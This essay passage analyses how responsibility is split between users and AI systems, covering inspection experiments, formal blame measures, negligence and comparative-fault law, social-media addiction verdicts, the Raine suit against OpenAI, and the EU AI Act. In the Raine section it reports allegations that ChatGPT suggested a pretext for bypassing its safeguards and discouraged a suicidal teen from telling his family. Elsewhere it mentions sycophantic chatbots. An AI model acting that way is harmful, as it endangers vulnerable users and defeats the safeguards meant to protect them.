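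In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student saw a series of rectangles and decided whether each was a sound item (usually shorter) or a defective one (usually longer). A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Half the students had an easier task because the lengths of sound and defective items overlapped less. All the students used both a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The predictions come from a model of an inspector who perfectly combines their own view of the rectangle with the system's verdict.

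| Student's task | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when students with the harder task used the strong system. Those students took much more responsibility for the decision than they should have, which made their results worse than if they had followed the light every time.

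The students also judged how far another person using each system would remain responsible. On a seven-point scale, their ratings averaged 5.9 for the weak system and either 4.3 or 5.0 for the strong one, depending on the students' own task. If jurors think the same way, a company that advertises its chatbot as highly accurate weakens its argument that users should have checked its answers.

A second experiment, with 30 students, compared two systems that were equally good at telling sound items from defective ones. One shared the inspector's priorities, and the other was so averse to passing defects that it also flagged 65% of the sound items. The model predicts that human responsibility rises from 12% with the first system to 73% with the second, since a sensible inspector trusts an adviser less when its priorities differ from hers. But the students learned after every item whether they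 had been right, so they could notice the mismatch. A shopper whose chatbot has a hidden sponsor gets no such feedback, so she may not realize that she should take the decision back from it.

### The user who always follows

Douer and Meyer designed their measure to show whether a human "in the loop" contributes anything, so zero is the right score for someone who always follows the system. But it would be badly misleading as a measure of blame. The four bookkeepers who copied the same wrong date all score zero if they always copy the chatbot's dates, including the one who had time to spare and the one who was swamped. So would a pilot who obeyed a faulty aid with accurate gauges in front of him. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, they all score 1 for the resulting error, because each could have prevented it by checking.

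The two measures give opposite extremes for the same person because one measures where her decisions usually came from and the other measures whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. Neither accounts for how hard it would have been for her to resist. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral judgements.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds these elements. In simplified form, its measure compares what a person did with an alternative:

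Blameworthiness = extra risk × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

The extra risk is how much more likely the harm was than under the alternative, and the extra cost is what the alternative would have cost her. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* means that a given cost excuses her less.

Suppose two bookkeepers each file on a date that has a 2% chance of being wrong, and *N* is $40. The first could have checked the date using $4 worth of her time, so her blameworthiness is 0.02 × 36/40, or 0.018. The second had two hundred filings to finish, and checking would have cost her $36 in lost work, so hers is 0.02 × 4/40, or 0.002. Although they did the same thing, the first is nine times as blameworthy because she had more capacity to resist.

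The same calculation applies to the company. If it could have put a link to the tax office's page beside every date for a fraction of a cent, the cost is almost no excuse for leaving it out. The company also doesn't become less blameworthy when the bookkeeper becomes more so. If the law has to place the cost on one of them, it could follow the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing it on whoever could most cheaply have avoided the accident. For an error repeated across millions of conversations, that will often be the company.

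The numbers are hard to set. Choosing *N* is a moral decision about how far inconvenience excuses someone, which no experiment can settle. The effort of resisting can at least be measured in principle, for instance by counting how many refusals it takes to retrain a feed.

### How courts divide fault

Negligence law already weighs risk against cost. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. The bookkeeper makes the same comparison when she decides whether a date is worth checking.

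When both sides were careless, most American states reduce the injured person's compensation by her share of the fault, a rule called comparative fault. In California, which adopted it in 1975, someone who loses $100,000 and was 30% at fault recovers $70,000. Many other states award nothing to anyone more than half at fault. Jurors set the percentages without a formula.

In California, children have to be only as careful as a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience, and a child under five can't be negligent. Jurors would therefore compare a nine-year-old who couldn't stop using Instagram with a careful nine-year-old. Her parents' carelessness doesn't count as hers, but it can reduce her damages. Each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so if jurors assign 20% of the fault to her parents, the companies owe her 20% less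 of those damages.

Vulnerable adults get less consistent treatment. Courts usually make no allowance for mental illness when someone injures another person, but many make some allowance when judging how well a person looked after her own safety. Some defendants have a duty to protect people from themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient had injured herself in a hospital that knew she was at risk of doing so. The New Jersey Supreme Court did not let the hospital cite her act as contributory negligence, because the hospital's duty included preventing such acts. One of the hardest questions in the current lawsuits is whether a chatbot company has a comparable duty when it knows a user is in crisis.

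### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their services since childhood. She argued that the companies had designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud.

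The two shares add up to 100%, leaving nothing for the plaintiff, her parents, or TikTok and Snap, which had settled with her before the trial. The percentages alone don't show whether jurors could have given her a share and decided on zero, or whether the verdict form asked them only to divide responsibility between the two companies. The split would be some evidence of how ordinary people judge a child's ability to stop scrolling only if jurors could have given her a share.

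The split doesn't measure causation in either formal sense. A juror could have given Meta 70% because the plaintiff spent more time on Instagram, because Instagram's features harmed her more, or because Meta's conduct seemed worse. The jury also didn't have to decide that she was unable to stop, because California law only requires a company's negligence to be a substantial factor in the harm, and it can be one even if the user had some control.

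The case is a bellwether, a test case for many similar suits. Meta and YouTube then asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed, YouTube in July, so the verdict may not stand (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

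State governments are also bringing cases. Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August, and eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse OpenAI of, among other things, presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. That claim depends mainly on what the company told the public, so one user's failure to resist matters much less than it would in a suit over her own injury.

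### The Raine case and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful.

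In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. It pointed out that its terms forbade people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbade everyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. It also said that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

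Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The complaint alleges that the chatbot itself suggested a pretext for getting past its safeguards and discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress. It also alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued.

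If the figure of more than 100 prompts is right, it helps both sides. It shows that Adam repeatedly received good advice, but also that the system detected the danger more than 100 times, which in Chockler and Halpern's terms raises the blame of whoever could have acted on that knowledge. The figure is weak evidence of his capacity to resist. By the fiftieth prompt, he was learning nothing new from them, and a boy in a suicidal crisis is a poor example of someone who weighs a warning and freely decides to carry on. The terms of service are weaker evidence still, since American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

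In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to argue that here, because it had trained ChatGPT to respond to users who talk about suicide. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages through comparative fault, and jurors would then have to compare Adam's conduct with that of a careful 16-year-old.

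The defence may never reach that stage if ChatGPT isn't legally a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability will extend to language models. The negligence claim doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

The case was still pending in December 2026. A San Francisco judge had grouped it with 12 others at the end of January (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remained a central dispute (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newer suits comes from the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, who says his son would never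 have used ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

### The European Union's tests

The EU's AI Act regulates companies in advance instead of dividing fault after an injury. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Its main test for manipulation has four parts:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
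3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third part requires a comparison with what people would have done without the technique, which randomised experiments can provide but a chat log can't. The fourth part requires significant harm, which excludes most of the influence for which consent is at issue. A wasted evening, for example, would hardly qualify, although the Act's preamble, which guides its interpretation, states that harms can accumulate over time.

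Philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, but the preamble covers both techniques that people don't notice and those they are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". The case of the advertising expert who understands exactly why she is seeing baby products could therefore fall within the ban, if the other parts of the test were met. A company can't avoid the ban just by disclosing what it does. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply. A chatbot's sycophancy may be an unintended by-product of training, and a company could argue that it isn't a purposeful technique even if its effects are just as strong.

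A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This rule treats a child's vulnerability as a reason to prohibit the system, while comparative fault makes allowances for the child when dividing blame.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias, but only in systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and "remain aware" of the bias. Article 14 doesn't protect a bookkeeper who uses an ordinary chatbot to look up tax dates, since that chatbot isn't high-risk.

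Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a weak safeguard. For example, the trained doctors still followed ChatGPT's errors. Douer and Meyer's measure would be a useful check. If a recruiter's decisions are almost perfectly predictable from the software's output, she isn't overseeing much. But the score can't show whether she should be deciding more herself, because the software may make better decisions.

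The AI Act doesn't settle who compensates an injured user. A separate EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. OpenAI's argument in San Francisco would therefore be much harder to make in Europe. The directive still allows courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault, so the question of what users could have done will arise there too.

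### Shifting blame to the user

Measuring how well users could have resisted may give companies a new way to blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system protects the technology by absorbing the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. One example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, though years of flying with automation had given them little practice at the skills they suddenly needed.

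Users of consumer products are more exposed to blame than pilots because they have no training, no union and no say in the design. A company could argue in court that 42% of people in an experiment rejected the chatbot's wrong advice, so the plaintiff could have too. The misuse defence in the Raine case already works this way, by holding a teenager to rules he probably never read.

Refusing to measure users' control also has drawbacks. If regulators assume that nobody can resist, companies are safest taking choices away from everyone, including people who enjoy watching cooking videos for three hours and patients who want blunt answers about their diagnoses. Without measurement, it would also be harder to find out which changes help. The tests of vague disclosures, for example, measured what users could do, and the results are evidence against companies that rely on such disclosures. Douer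 and Meyer likewise expect their measure to protect operators by identifying cases where someone is legally responsible for an outcome she barely influenced.

The reply gives persuasive reasons for researchers to measure resistance, but the results can still be misread, because their meaning depends largely on how the experimenter got people to resist. If people resist once ten cents is at stake, that is some evidence about their own choices. If they resist only with a traffic light beside each diagnosis, or a time limit that works, that is evidence about the company, which could have supplied such a tool.

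The user's responsibility isn't fully separate from the system's. People may have seen no reason to check because the chatbot sounded so confident, and that tone is a design choice. The gap between the paid and unpaid groups is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular plaintiff could have resisted.

In the Raine case, the most useful evidence would show how people in a similar state respond to ChatGPT's prompts to seek help. If many of them contact a crisis line after the first few prompts but almost nobody does after the twentieth, then continuing to repeat the prompt did little to help, and OpenAI had reason to try something else. The company is far better able than any family to collect this evidence.
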